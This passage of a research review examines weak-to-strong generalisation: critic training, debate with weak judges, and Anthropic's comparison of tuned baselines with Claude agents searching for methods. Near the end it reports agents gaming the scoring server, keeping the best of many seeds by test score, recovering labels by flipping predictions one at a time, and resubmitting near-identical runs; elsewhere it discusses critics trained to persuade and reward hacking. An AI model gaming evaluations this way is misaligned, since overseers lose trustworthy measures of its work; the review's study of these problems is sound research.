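Suppose one of two candidates follows the truth and the other follows political leaning. Only questions on which they disagree can help researchers choose between them. The teacher labels some of these questions, and researchers keep the candidate that matches more of the labels. If the teacher's errors are independent, the chance of keeping the candidate that follows the truth is as follows.

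| Teacher's accuracy where the candidates disagree | 25 labels | 101 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 98% | over 99% |
| 60% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 15% | 2% |

A couple of dozen mediocre labels can be enough to choose correctly, but if the teacher shares the political bias, more labels only make the wrong choice more certain. A teacher that is right 80% of the time overall could still be wrong on most of the statements where the politically biased answer differs from the true one. Choosing which of a CCS probe's two groups is true is much easier, because the two candidates disagree on every question, so any teacher that is usually right is good enough.

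The labels also have to keep their influence. Wen and colleagues found that starting ICM from correct labels gave about the same average accuracy on TruthfulQA as starting from random ones. The search can overwrite its starting labels, so a few weak labels would probably need to stay fixed to steer it. Qiu and colleagues warn that too many unlabelled questions can outweigh the labelled ones.

Weak labels would help less with questions that have no answer. The supervised probe in Canavan and colleagues' study handled the political opinions well because its training gave them a target of 0.5. A weak teacher's soft labels might also be near 0.5 for these questions, but they would be near 0.5 for hard arithmetic too, where the strong model may know the answer.

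## Can a strong model help the weak one judge better by writing critiques?

Critiques from a stronger model can improve a weak judge's decisions, at least if the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks the critiques. The baselines so far either use the weak teacher's judgement as it is or do without it, whereas critic training tries to improve that judgement first.

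### How critic training works

The strong student writes a critique of a proposed answer, for example that the answer confuses mass with weight, and the weak teacher reads the critique before judging the answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the student for useful critiques.

Direct training only works if the student disagrees with some of its labels, but critic training doesn't need that disagreement because it improves the labels. If the teacher is right 65% of the time alone and 78% with critiques, and the ceiling is 90%, a student that copied the improved labels perfectly would have a PGR of 0.52.

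The main difficulty is deciding which critiques are useful. With correct labels, researchers could reward critiques that lead the teacher to the right verdict, but they could also train the student directly on those labels. Without labels, the reward has to come from the models, for example from the teacher's rating of how helpful a critique is or its confidence after reading one. Such rewards favour critiques that the teacher finds convincing, whether or not they are true.

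It is unclear which reward the baseline at Anthropic used. Wen and colleagues describe it only as reinforcement learning that teaches the student to assist the teacher with critiques. Edge's *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research* (2026), a machine-written summary of the documentation for their code, adds only that the strong model critiques and refines the weak labels. Neither source specifies whether the final predictions come from the teacher aided by a critique or from a student finetuned on the improved labels. If they come from the teacher, PGR would measure how well the teacher does with help, and the student would have no chance to improve on its labels.

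### When does a critique improve a label?

A simple model shows what critic training needs. Let $w$ be the teacher's accuracy without help, and $c$ the share of critiques that point to the right verdict. When a critique contradicts the teacher's own view, the teacher gives way with probability $g$ if the critique is right and $b$ if it is wrong. If the two models' errors are independent, the teacher's accuracy changes by

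$$(1-w)\,c\,g - w\,(1-c)\,b$$

The first term counts the errors that critiques correct, and the second counts the new errors they cause. If the teacher is right 65% of the time and the critic 80%, and the teacher accepts 60% of good critiques and 30% of bad ones, accuracy rises by 16.8 − 3.9 = 12.9 percentage points.

If the teacher can't tell good critiques from bad ones, $g$ equals $b$ and the formula simplifies to $g(c-w)$, so the critic helps only if it is more accurate than the teacher. If bad critiques are more persuasive than good ones, even a critic more accurate than the teacher can make the teacher less accurate. For example, with a critic that is right 70% of the time, $g = 0.6$ and $b = 0.9$, the teacher loses about 3 points.

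Critic training therefore assumes that the teacher can separate good critiques from persuasive bad ones. This is plausible because checking a flaw is often easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes a clear example among its test tasks. The answer assigns "true" or "false" to each variable in a logical formula made of many short clauses, all of which must hold, and the critique names a clause that fails. Finding that clause may mean going through the whole formula, but the judge can confirm the failure by checking that clause alone. To confirm that an answer is correct, the judge would have to check every clause. So critiques should be better at exposing wrong answers than at confirming right ones.

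The student also has to be able to learn to write good critiques. Wen and colleagues used a student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with 0.5 billion, and they report that approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on models this small.

### Critics for human reviewers

The idea began as a way to help human judges. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI finetuned language models, without reinforcement learning, on critiques written by people, mostly of short summaries that had to cover one aspect of a text. People looking for flaws in the summaries found about 50% more of them with the model's help. When a summary was deliberately misleading, they found the planted flaw 50% more often.

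Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. They also wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but on most tasks their skill as critics kept up. However, Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend, as models grew, of the ability to name a flaw catching up with the ability to tell that an answer was flawed. They concluded that even large models can probably detect flaws that they don't put into words. A weak judge who sees only the critique would not learn about these flaws.

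Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, added reinforcement learning. The critic, CriticGPT, came from the GPT-4 family and reviewed code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and then ranked several critiques of the edited code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic.

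Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made itself, and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Reinforcement learning improved the critics at every size tested. By a rough extrapolation, a model without it would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many of the inserted bugs.

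But the contractors who ranked these critiques knew where the bug was, because they had put it there. McAleese and colleagues also collected rankings of critiques on unedited code, where nobody had that knowledge. The contractors agreed with each other less, and critics trained on this data performed worse. A weak teacher without correct labels also lacks that knowledge, and it is a much poorer judge than an experienced programmer.

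CriticGPT also invented bugs, which McAleese and colleagues warn could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Longer critiques caught more real problems but also contained more false ones. Contractors who started from the model's critique often deleted some of its comments. Their reviews were more complete than reviews people wrote without the model, and contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own.

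### Debate as a source of weak labels

In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case the opponent does some of the judge's checking. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes an early use of debate in weak-to-strong training. Two auxiliary models debated each question-and-answer pair in SciQ for several rounds. The weak teacher read their final arguments and labelled the pair, and the student trained on those labels.

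*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) tested a fuller version, with Qwen-7B as the teacher and Qwen-14B as both the debater and the student.

1. Two copies of the strong model debate whether a proposed answer is correct. A random draw decides which side each copy takes, and the debate lasts three turns.
2. The researchers add the transcript to the example and finetune the teacher on such examples with correct labels. The teacher can thus learn how far to trust the arguments.
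3. They repeat this to get four teachers, each with its own set of debates.
4. The average of the four teachers' predictions becomes the weak label for the student.

This method does not train the debaters, so it is almost the reverse of critic training, which trains the critic to suit the judge. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent, with PGR in brackets.

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Anthropic HH (preferences) |
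|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher without debates | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Direct training | 91.5 (0.44) | 88.0 (0.51) | 88.2 (0.30) | 49.5 (0.35) |
| Confidence loss | 91.4 (0.41) | 88.2 (0.56) | 87.9 (0.17) | 49.5 (0.35) |
| One teacher with debates | 91.7 (0.50) | 88.2 (0.56) | 88.4 (0.39) | 49.5 (0.35) |
| Four teachers with debates | 92.6 (0.76) | 88.7 (0.69) | 88.8 (0.57) | 50.2 (0.70) |
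| Ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

The teacher and ceiling models are only 2 to 4 points of accuracy apart, so the large differences in PGR between the full method and direct training amount to 0.6 to 1.1 points. The preference result is probably uninformative, because even the ceiling model did hardly better than guessing.

When a single teacher read debates, its student gained at most 0.2 points over direct training. Most of the improvement came from averaging four teachers that had read different debates. Four teachers that shared the same debates and differed only in their finetuning did barely better than one, so averaging alone doesn't explain the gain. Still, there was no test of four teachers without debates, and longer debates lowered accuracy.

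Lang and colleagues also tried something closer to a critique of the weak label, having the strong model argue once against whatever answer the unaided teacher had chosen. This changed the student's accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.1 points compared with direct training. A single advocate for a randomly chosen answer did about as badly. They ruled out GPT-2 as a teacher from the start because they thought such models were too weak to work with a stronger one.

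### Do weak judges check what a critic tells them?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic based on the same strong model then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge saw only the solution and the argument for it.

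The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. The ranges in the table cover shorter and longer versions of each format.

| Critic and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
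|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

(The first gain was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. The changes in the last two rows are not statistically significant.)

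In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judges largely stopped checking solutions once they had a critique, and summarised the critic's verdict as if it were evidence. These critics were also no better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones. That explains why the judges' scores hardly changed, since following a critic that is only as accurate as the judge makes no difference on average. With a less accurate or dishonest critic, the same habit would probably have lowered the scores. The smallest of these judges, Qwen3-4B, is eight times the size of the teacher in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

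When critics helped, they mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions, as expected if flaws are easier to confirm than correctness. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more valuable improvement for reinforcement learning, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it. One critique was enough, since further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

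The successful judges scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so their labels were about as good as the critic's. Researchers could have used the critic's labels directly, as unsupervised elicitation does. The judge would then be useful mainly for catching a critic that deliberately argues for a false label. These experiments didn't test that, since every critic was free to argue for the label it would have chosen itself.

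Five pairs are also too few to establish why debate works for some judges and not others. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, who ran the experiments, say in summary that debate helped once the judge's capability passed a threshold. The paper instead emphasises the critic's lead over the judge and the judge's willingness to check. More capable pairs had both, so the data fit either explanation.

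Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared debate, consultancy and unaided judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate gave little or no gain over consultancy when the judge could see all the relevant material. Results look much better when the judge can't. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a text that the judge had not read. Judge models reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% for a naive baseline, and human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%. Some of this gain must come from the debaters quoting the text, which can't explain a gain when the judge already has all the material.

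### Training critics to persuade

Most of those critics and debaters were only prompted. Reinforcement learning rewards a critic for whatever persuades the judge, and the effect seems to depend on whether an opponent argues back.

Khan and colleagues optimised their debaters for persuasiveness without using correct labels, and this made judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar benefit from actually training the debater. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to win debates before a judge of about GPT-4's ability, and then beat its earlier version 82.5% of the time. As the debaters improved, they quoted more evidence from the text.

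The same study also trained advocates without an opponent. They repeated themselves more and learned arguments that convinced their own judge but not other models, and they didn't learn to use more evidence. The researchers think an opponent discourages this kind of exploitation during training. Critic training, at least in its basic form, is more like training a lone advocate than like debate, because it has one critic and one judge, and nobody answers the critic.

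An opponent may matter most when the judge is weak. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model using a judge model's verdicts as the reward. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems alone. They compared training with one turn from a single speaker, two turns with a reply from a second speaker, and three turns with a further reply from the first. The judge's verdicts stayed most reliable during training with three turns and least reliable with one, and the trained model's accuracy followed the same order. Preliminary runs with the ordinary judge showed no benefit from the third turn.

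This is consistent with the finding that one critique is enough, because that finding concerned fixed models. A rebuttal that changes few verdicts with fixed models could still stop a model in training from learning to exploit the judge. But even with a reply from an opponent, the weakened judge was much less reliable than the ordinary one, so debate didn't make up for the judge's weakness.

### Weak critics of strong models

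*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles by having the weak model write a critique, which the strong model uses to revise its own answer. The weak model only has to suggest a direction that isn't misleading, such as checking a boundary case. It doesn't have to solve the problem or judge the result.

They first tried this without training, using a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model to critique a 14-billion-parameter one. They tested the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval, which measures whether a model follows exact instructions. To study the effect of critique quality, they also reused single critiques on several answers to the same question. They called a critique "helpful" if it had turned a wrong answer into a right one and "harmful" if it had done the opposite. The table gives the percentage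 of questions with at least one correct answer in 4 or 16 tries.

| Critique | GPQA, 4 tries | GPQA, 16 tries | IFEval, 4 tries | IFEval, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 74.8 | 83.8 | 72.3 | 77.8 |
| A new one for each answer | 77.3 | 90.4 | 84.6 | 90.8 |
| One helpful critique, reused | 80.3 | 92.4 | 86.0 | 90.9 |
| One random critique, reused | 72.2 | 87.4 | 83.0 | 88.5 |
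| One harmful critique, reused | 68.2 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 88.0 |

On GPQA, a harmful critique was worse than no critique, by more than 6 points with four tries and by half a point with sixteen. So a strong model doesn't reliably ignore bad advice from a weaker one.

The gains are harder to interpret. On IFEval, even harmful critiques produced about four fifths of the improvement at sixteen tries, which suggests that much of it came from a second attempt at the answer. Jin and colleagues didn't include the obvious comparison, a strong model revising without any critique. Counting the best of sixteen tries also rewards variety, since random guessing on a four-option question would include the right answer 99% of the time. With a single try, critiques raised accuracy on GPQA only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

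Jin and colleagues filter the critiques before using them for training. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, the weak model critiques each one, and the strong model revises. A critique passes if the revised answer is correct and the critique meets a rubric for relevance and usefulness. Without the rubric, any vague critique would pass if the answer was correct both before and after revision. A frozen copy of the strong model then predicts the next words with the critique in its prompt, and the strong model learns to make the same predictions without seeing the critique. After each round, the improved model writes new answers and the weak model critiques them.

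On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still there at the end of training. On GPQA, with a smaller pair of Qwen3 models, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% after the last round. The peak partly reflects luck, because it is the highest of ten measurements, one after each round, on only 121 test questions.

The filter needs the correct answer to every training question. Someone who has those answers could train the strong model on them directly, but Jin and colleagues don't report that comparison or a PGR. They motivate the method with tasks too hard for the supervisor to label. On such tasks only the rubric would remain, and a critique can be relevant and specific but still wrong.

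## How much does each baseline recover on the same data?

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the most direct comparison of the standard baselines in April 2026, testing five of them on the same models and data. Most had a PGR of around 0.2. AI agents then searched for better methods on the same testbed and reached 0.97. The agents chose methods by their scores on the test data, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, but the methods give some idea of where the baselines lose performance.

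### One teacher, one student and three tasks

Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student. They wanted a teacher that was better than chance but far behind the student, and models small enough to finetune in under two hours. All three tasks require a judgement between two options.

| Task | Training data and familiar test | Unfamiliar test |
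|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two chat replies | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Checking answers to maths problems | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Checking computer code | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The researchers tried to remove shortcuts from the data. For example, the code problems have equal numbers of right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty, so a model can't do well just by calling solutions to hard problems wrong.

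### What the baselines scored

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four baselines: direct training, confidence filtering, unsupervised elicitation and critic training. The fifth was zero-shot prompting, using a prompt that Anthropic had optimised for its own base models. The best tuned method reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat test set that combined familiar and unfamiliar data. Anthropic describes a later score of 0.47 on code as double the human baseline, which implies a baseline of just under 0.24. Wen and colleagues plot the other scores in a bar chart without giving exact figures.

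They don't name the method that reached 0.23, but two of their captions describe the grey square that marks the human result on chat. One describes it as the baseline implementation of weak-to-strong generalisation from Burns and colleagues, and the other as the strongest human baseline. If both are right, the best baseline was probably direct training, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization and PGR Metric*, a machine-written summary of the released code, lists as the standard method. Confidence filtering is also possible, since Burns and colleagues introduced it in their 2023 paper too. Unsupervised elicitation and critic training don't fit the first caption. So after a week of tuning, probably none of the more elaborate methods beat direct training on chat.

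Critic training was at a disadvantage because the student was small, and reinforcement learning mostly failed on models of this size. According to SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, another automatic summary of the code, the researchers left few-shot elicitation out of the main experiments because putting examples in the prompt mostly failed too. The elicitation baseline therefore used only the student's zero-shot answers. In other studies, more elaborate versions of elicitation performed almost as well as training on correct labels, but with students of 8 to 70 billion parameters. A PGR of about 0.2 here is weak evidence against elicitation or critiques in general.

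### Other baselines on similar preference data

The comparison at Anthropic also left out the confidence loss. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside direct training on six preference datasets, including HelpSteer3. The third baseline was SEAM, in which the strong model uses stated principles to write reasons for a judgement and the weak model makes the final choice. SEAM resembles critic training without the reinforcement learning. The students had 8 billion parameters and the teachers had 1 or 1.7 billion.

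The researchers trained each student on one dataset, then tested it on that dataset and on others with the same broad aim, such as helpfulness. They also tested their own method, ANCHOR, which adds a penalty when the student's internal activations drift too far from those of the original model. The table gives some results as percentage points of accuracy above or below the teacher.

| Method and student | Trained on | Familiar test | Unfamiliar tests |
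|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training, Qwen | Anthropic Harmless | +1.48 | RAIL +0.52 |
| SEAM, Llama | HelpSteer3 | −15.67 | Anthropic Helpful +9.95, UltraFeedback +6.25 |
| ANCHOR, Qwen | HelpSteer3 | +0.33 | Anthropic Helpful −2.61, UltraFeedback +4.69 |

The confidence loss was no more reliable than direct training. One Qwen student had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 15.4 on familiar data, but its transfer to a second dataset was slightly negative. The PGR could be that high only because the student's teacher and ceiling were almost equally accurate. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons.

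SEAM looks useless on the data it trained on but excellent on the other two datasets. A single score covering both kinds of test, like the PGRs on Anthropic's chat task, could hide a difference that large.

### What the AI agents found

Wen and colleagues gave the same problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents shared their findings and code, and a server returned a PGR for every set of predictions they submitted. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, the best method had a PGR of 0.97 on chat. The search cost about $18,000. When the researchers assigned no directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, but they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

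The comparison between the human researchers and the agents was uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison". For the same reasons, the jump from 0.23 to 0.97 doesn't measure how badly the researchers had tuned the baselines.

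Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, though not the one that scored 0.97.

| Method | Main change from direct training | PGR on chat |
|---|---|---|
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels that the student has trouble learning | 0.62 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains on confident labels first and on all labels later | 0.68 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the labels that fit the student's own representations | 0.75 |
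| EM posterior | Estimates the teacher's error rate for each example and corrects the labels | 0.78 |
| CCS with evolution strategy | Favours labels that agree with an unsupervised probe, then rewards consistent answers | 0.93 |

### Confident labels first, the rest later

The MDL curriculum uses the same information as confidence filtering but doesn't permanently discard any labels.

1. The student trains for two epochs on the half of the examples that the teacher labelled most confidently.
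2. The same student then trains for three epochs on all the examples, at half the learning rate.

(MDL stands for minimum description length. The idea is that confident labels follow a pattern that the student can compress.)

The order probably matters because a student can start to learn its teacher's errors during the first pass through the data. Here the student trains on the cleaner labels first, and smaller update steps later make it harder for the noisier labels to undo what it has learned. The second phase still includes the harder examples that a filter would have removed.

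The curriculum does not use the student's own predictions or activations. If its PGR of 0.68 is even roughly right, the weak labels contained much more usable information than direct training or confidence filtering extracted.

### Choosing labels without relying on confidence

Overlap density is the method closest to confidence filtering. It also finetunes the student on a balanced subset of the weak labels, here half of them, and differs only in the score used to choose them. A label scores higher if a simple classifier can predict it from the student's internal activations, if similar examples have the same label, and if the example lies in a well-populated region of the data.

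Labels also score higher when the teacher's confidence in them is moderate, with the peak at a probability of around 0.89. A label at 0.99 scores lower on this measure than one at 0.89, whereas a confidence filter would rank the 0.99 label higher. The agents reasoned that a very confident label may come from a shortcut.

Checking neighbouring labels resembles the cut statistic. Unlike the learned filter that Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested, overlap density needs no correct labels.

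### Estimating the error rate for each example

The EM posterior method treats a weak label as evidence about the correct answer and estimates how strong that evidence is. It first puts two chat replies, A and B, into several prompts for the untrained student, in both orders. The difference between the student's log-probabilities for "A" and "B" gives a first estimate $\pi$ of the probability that A is better.

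Let $t$ be the probability that the teacher picks A when A is better, and $f$ the probability that it picks A when B is better. If the teacher picks A, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose that $\pi = 0.6$, $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.3$. The probability that A is better rises from 0.6 to 0.8 if the teacher picks A, and falls to 0.3 if it picks B. If the teacher is guessing on an example, $t$ and $f$ are equal and the probability stays at 0.6.

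The values of $t$ and $f$ vary between examples. They depend on the teacher's confidence, on the student's average preference and how much it changes between prompts, and on whether the two models agree. Nobody has correct labels to estimate them from, so the method looks for values that make the teacher's actual choices most likely. According to the model, the teacher picks A with probability

$$\pi t + (1-\pi) f$$

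If the teacher picks A much more often when $\pi$ is high than when it is low, $t$ must be larger than $f$. The student then trains on the corrected labels, its new predictions help to re-estimate the error rates, and the process repeats once more. (EM stands for expectation maximisation, the general name for alternating between these two steps.)

The new method generalises the 2023 study's product loss, which is the special case where the teacher's stated confidence is exactly $t$ and $f$ is $1-t$. The new method can learn that the teacher is overconfident, or that it is reliable only on certain examples. It still assumes that the student's initial predictions are informative and that the two models don't make the same mistakes for the same reasons. If both models score long replies too highly, their agreement will make a wrong label look more certain.

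The statistics are less clean than they look. Whether the models agree depends on the teacher's label, so the method uses that label to help predict the same label.

### Checking labels against a probe

The method that scored 0.93 first trains a contrast-consistent search (CCS) probe on the student's activations for each pair of replies in both orders. It then labels one of the probe's two groups as true, using the assignment that agrees with most of the weak labels.

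The method then compares each weak label with the probe's answer. If they agree, the example's weight is the higher of the two confidences; otherwise, its weight is very small. The student makes one pass over a training set sampled according to these weights.

In an invented example, the teacher is right on 70% of 10,000 questions, the probe is right on 75%, and their errors are independent. They agree on 6,000 questions and are both right on 5,250 of them, so 87.5% of the agreed labels are correct. By the rough measure for random errors used earlier, the agreed labels are equivalent to about 3,400 correct labels, compared with 1,600 for the full set. The 2,000 labels kept by a confidence filter, 90% of them correct, were equivalent to only about 1,300. Filtering by agreement does better because it removes many errors while keeping more of the data. The benefit shrinks if the probe makes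 the same mistakes as the teacher.

After this, the method stops using labels and improves the student by trial and error. It makes small random changes to the parameters and moves towards those that raise the following score on 200 unlabelled training examples:

$$\big(1 - |p - (1-p')|\big) \times |2p-1|$$

Here $p$ is the student's probability that A is better when A appears first, and $p'$ is its probability that B is better when B appears first. A student that gives 0.9 and then 0.2 is nearly consistent and scores $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. One that gives 0.9 both times favours whichever reply comes first, and scores $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$.

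A student that always preferred the longer reply would get a perfect score on this step, a weakness common to methods based on consistency. The earlier training on weak labels therefore has to steer the student towards quality first. The final predictions combine both orders and 16 separately trained students, leaving out the highest 15% and the lowest 15%.

### Which assumptions cost the baselines most?

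The agents' results suggest that direct training loses the most performance by treating every label the same way throughout training. Soft labels don't show which confident labels are wrong, and direct training doesn't control the order in which the student sees the examples. All five methods change how the labels are used, the order of the examples, or both.

Confidence filtering seems to choose labels poorly and then lose more by discarding the rest. Overlap density addresses the poor choice of labels, and the curriculum addresses the loss from discarding. Unsupervised elicitation has the opposite limitation because it relies on the student alone, even though the teacher is at least better than chance. The EM and CCS methods use both models and have the two highest scores among the methods that Wen and colleagues describe.

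This ranking is tentative because the methods differ in more than their main idea. The CCS method, for instance, averages 16 students and corrects for the order of the replies, and either step could have helped direct training too. Wen and colleagues report that the agents usually tested the parts of their methods separately and removed most of those that didn't help, but they don't publish the effect of each remaining part. The results also don't measure what critic training loses through its assumptions, because none of the five methods uses critiques.

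### Results on other tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues took two methods found using chat data and applied them to maths and code. They allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate, but not to the methods themselves.

| Method | Chat | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | Not stated | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The maths result is the best evidence that the agents found a method that works beyond one dataset. The second method, which depended on the student's zero-shot answers, left the student less accurate than its teacher on code.

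The researchers then tried the EM method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and another set of preferences about chat replies. Accuracy on held-out data rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The EM method had scored 0.78 and another method 0.97, but Anthropic's summary calls EM the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the description. Nobody has reported how the 0.97 method would do on a large model.

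Wen and colleagues attribute the poor result to the base model's preferences between the two replies, which were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. In the formula above, if $\pi$ is 0.5 for every example, the predicted chance that the teacher picks A is the average of $t$ and $f$. A good teacher with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ then has a predicted chance of 0.5, the same as one that guesses. The researchers had only asked the model to choose A or B in a single token. They suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better, but they haven't reported that experiment.

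### Unlimited access to the test score

The most serious objection to the agents' scores is that the agents could have their predictions scored as often as they liked, while a real supervisor would have no such score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set in effect became a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods.

Some agents directly exploited their access to test scores. One repeatedly trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also recovered correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the performance gap recovered (PGR) went up, starting with the five examples they were least sure about. On maths, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right. On code, they ran the solutions against tests, or grouped them by which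 language model had probably written them. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks.

Wen and colleagues reply that they detected and disqualified such entries, and that limiting submissions would have achieved little. The agents became more careful with their submissions under any practical limit, but the tricks disappeared only when the limit was around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. The researchers recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets instead, as they did with maths and code.

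Disqualification can remove recognisable cheating, but not the bias from choosing the best of many noisy scores. If repeated runs of one method had a standard deviation of 0.05 in PGR, the best of 150 runs would be about 0.13 above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 0.16. That is enough to make the order of methods at 0.75 and 0.78 meaningless, but far too little to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. Repeated selection could add more bias, since each round builds on the lucky results of the last.

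Recovering a few labels probably matters less. If the test had 1,000 questions and the teacher and ceiling were 20 percentage points apart, five corrected answers would add at most 0.025 to the fraction of the gap recovered.

The behaviour seems common. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers at Arcadia Impact describe an agent that decided a test score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row to get a lucky result. In another run, all the agents eventually did this, and they started again after the researchers intervened.

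A later experiment by an overlapping team used stricter rules. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train models to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, never saw the test examples, and didn't know that a further benchmark existed. On that hidden benchmark, their top-scoring methods still improved on the untrained model in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best scores are biased upwards because each is the highest of about 150.

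These were not weak-to-strong tasks, so they can't confirm the 0.97, but they suggest that agents can find methods that work beyond the benchmarks they optimise for. However, when Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise for only one benchmark, the method they found did not generalise. The April search used only the chat task, and no independent replication on its released testbed appears to have come out by early December 2026.

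## Why do recovered fractions differ so much between studies?

Part of the difference comes from the formula. The same student can have a PGR of 83% and a recovery over the untrained student of 12%, because PGR measures progress from the teacher's score and recovery measures it from the student's own score before training. Even with the same formula, the result depends on how good the ceiling model is, how far it is ahead of the teacher, and whether researchers used correct labels to make choices during the experiment.

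### One student, three fractions

Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a student, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, on randomly chosen weak labels for multiple-choice questions. Its teacher scores 43.1%. The student scores 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on the weak labels, and 81.2% after training on correct ones.

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{74.7-73.8}{81.2-73.8} = 0.12 \qquad \text{PGR} = \frac{74.7-43.1}{81.2-43.1} = 0.83$$

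The untrained student also has a PGR, which is (73.8 − 43.1)/38.1 = 0.81.

All three numbers are correct. The PGR of 0.83 is the fraction of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling that the finished model closed, and the 0.81 is the fraction it had already closed before training began. The recovery of 0.12 measures only the effect of the weak labels, which added 0.9 points, as a share of what correct labels would have added. People comparing methods of training on weak labels mostly want to know the recovery.

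The next table applies both formulas to other results. The last row uses scores from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, averaged over 180 runs with the confidence loss.

| Experiment | Teacher | Untrained student | Trained student | Ceiling | PGR before training | PGR after training | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, questions, random selection | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
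| OLMo2-13B, questions, learned filter | 43.1 | 73.8 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B, questions, random selection | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| OLMo2-13B, chess, random selection | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 54.5 | −1.10 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Language tasks, average | 79.2 | 75.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 | −0.58 | 0.46 | 0.66 |

If $u$ is the PGR before training, then

$$\text{PGR} = u + (1-u)\times\text{recovery}$$

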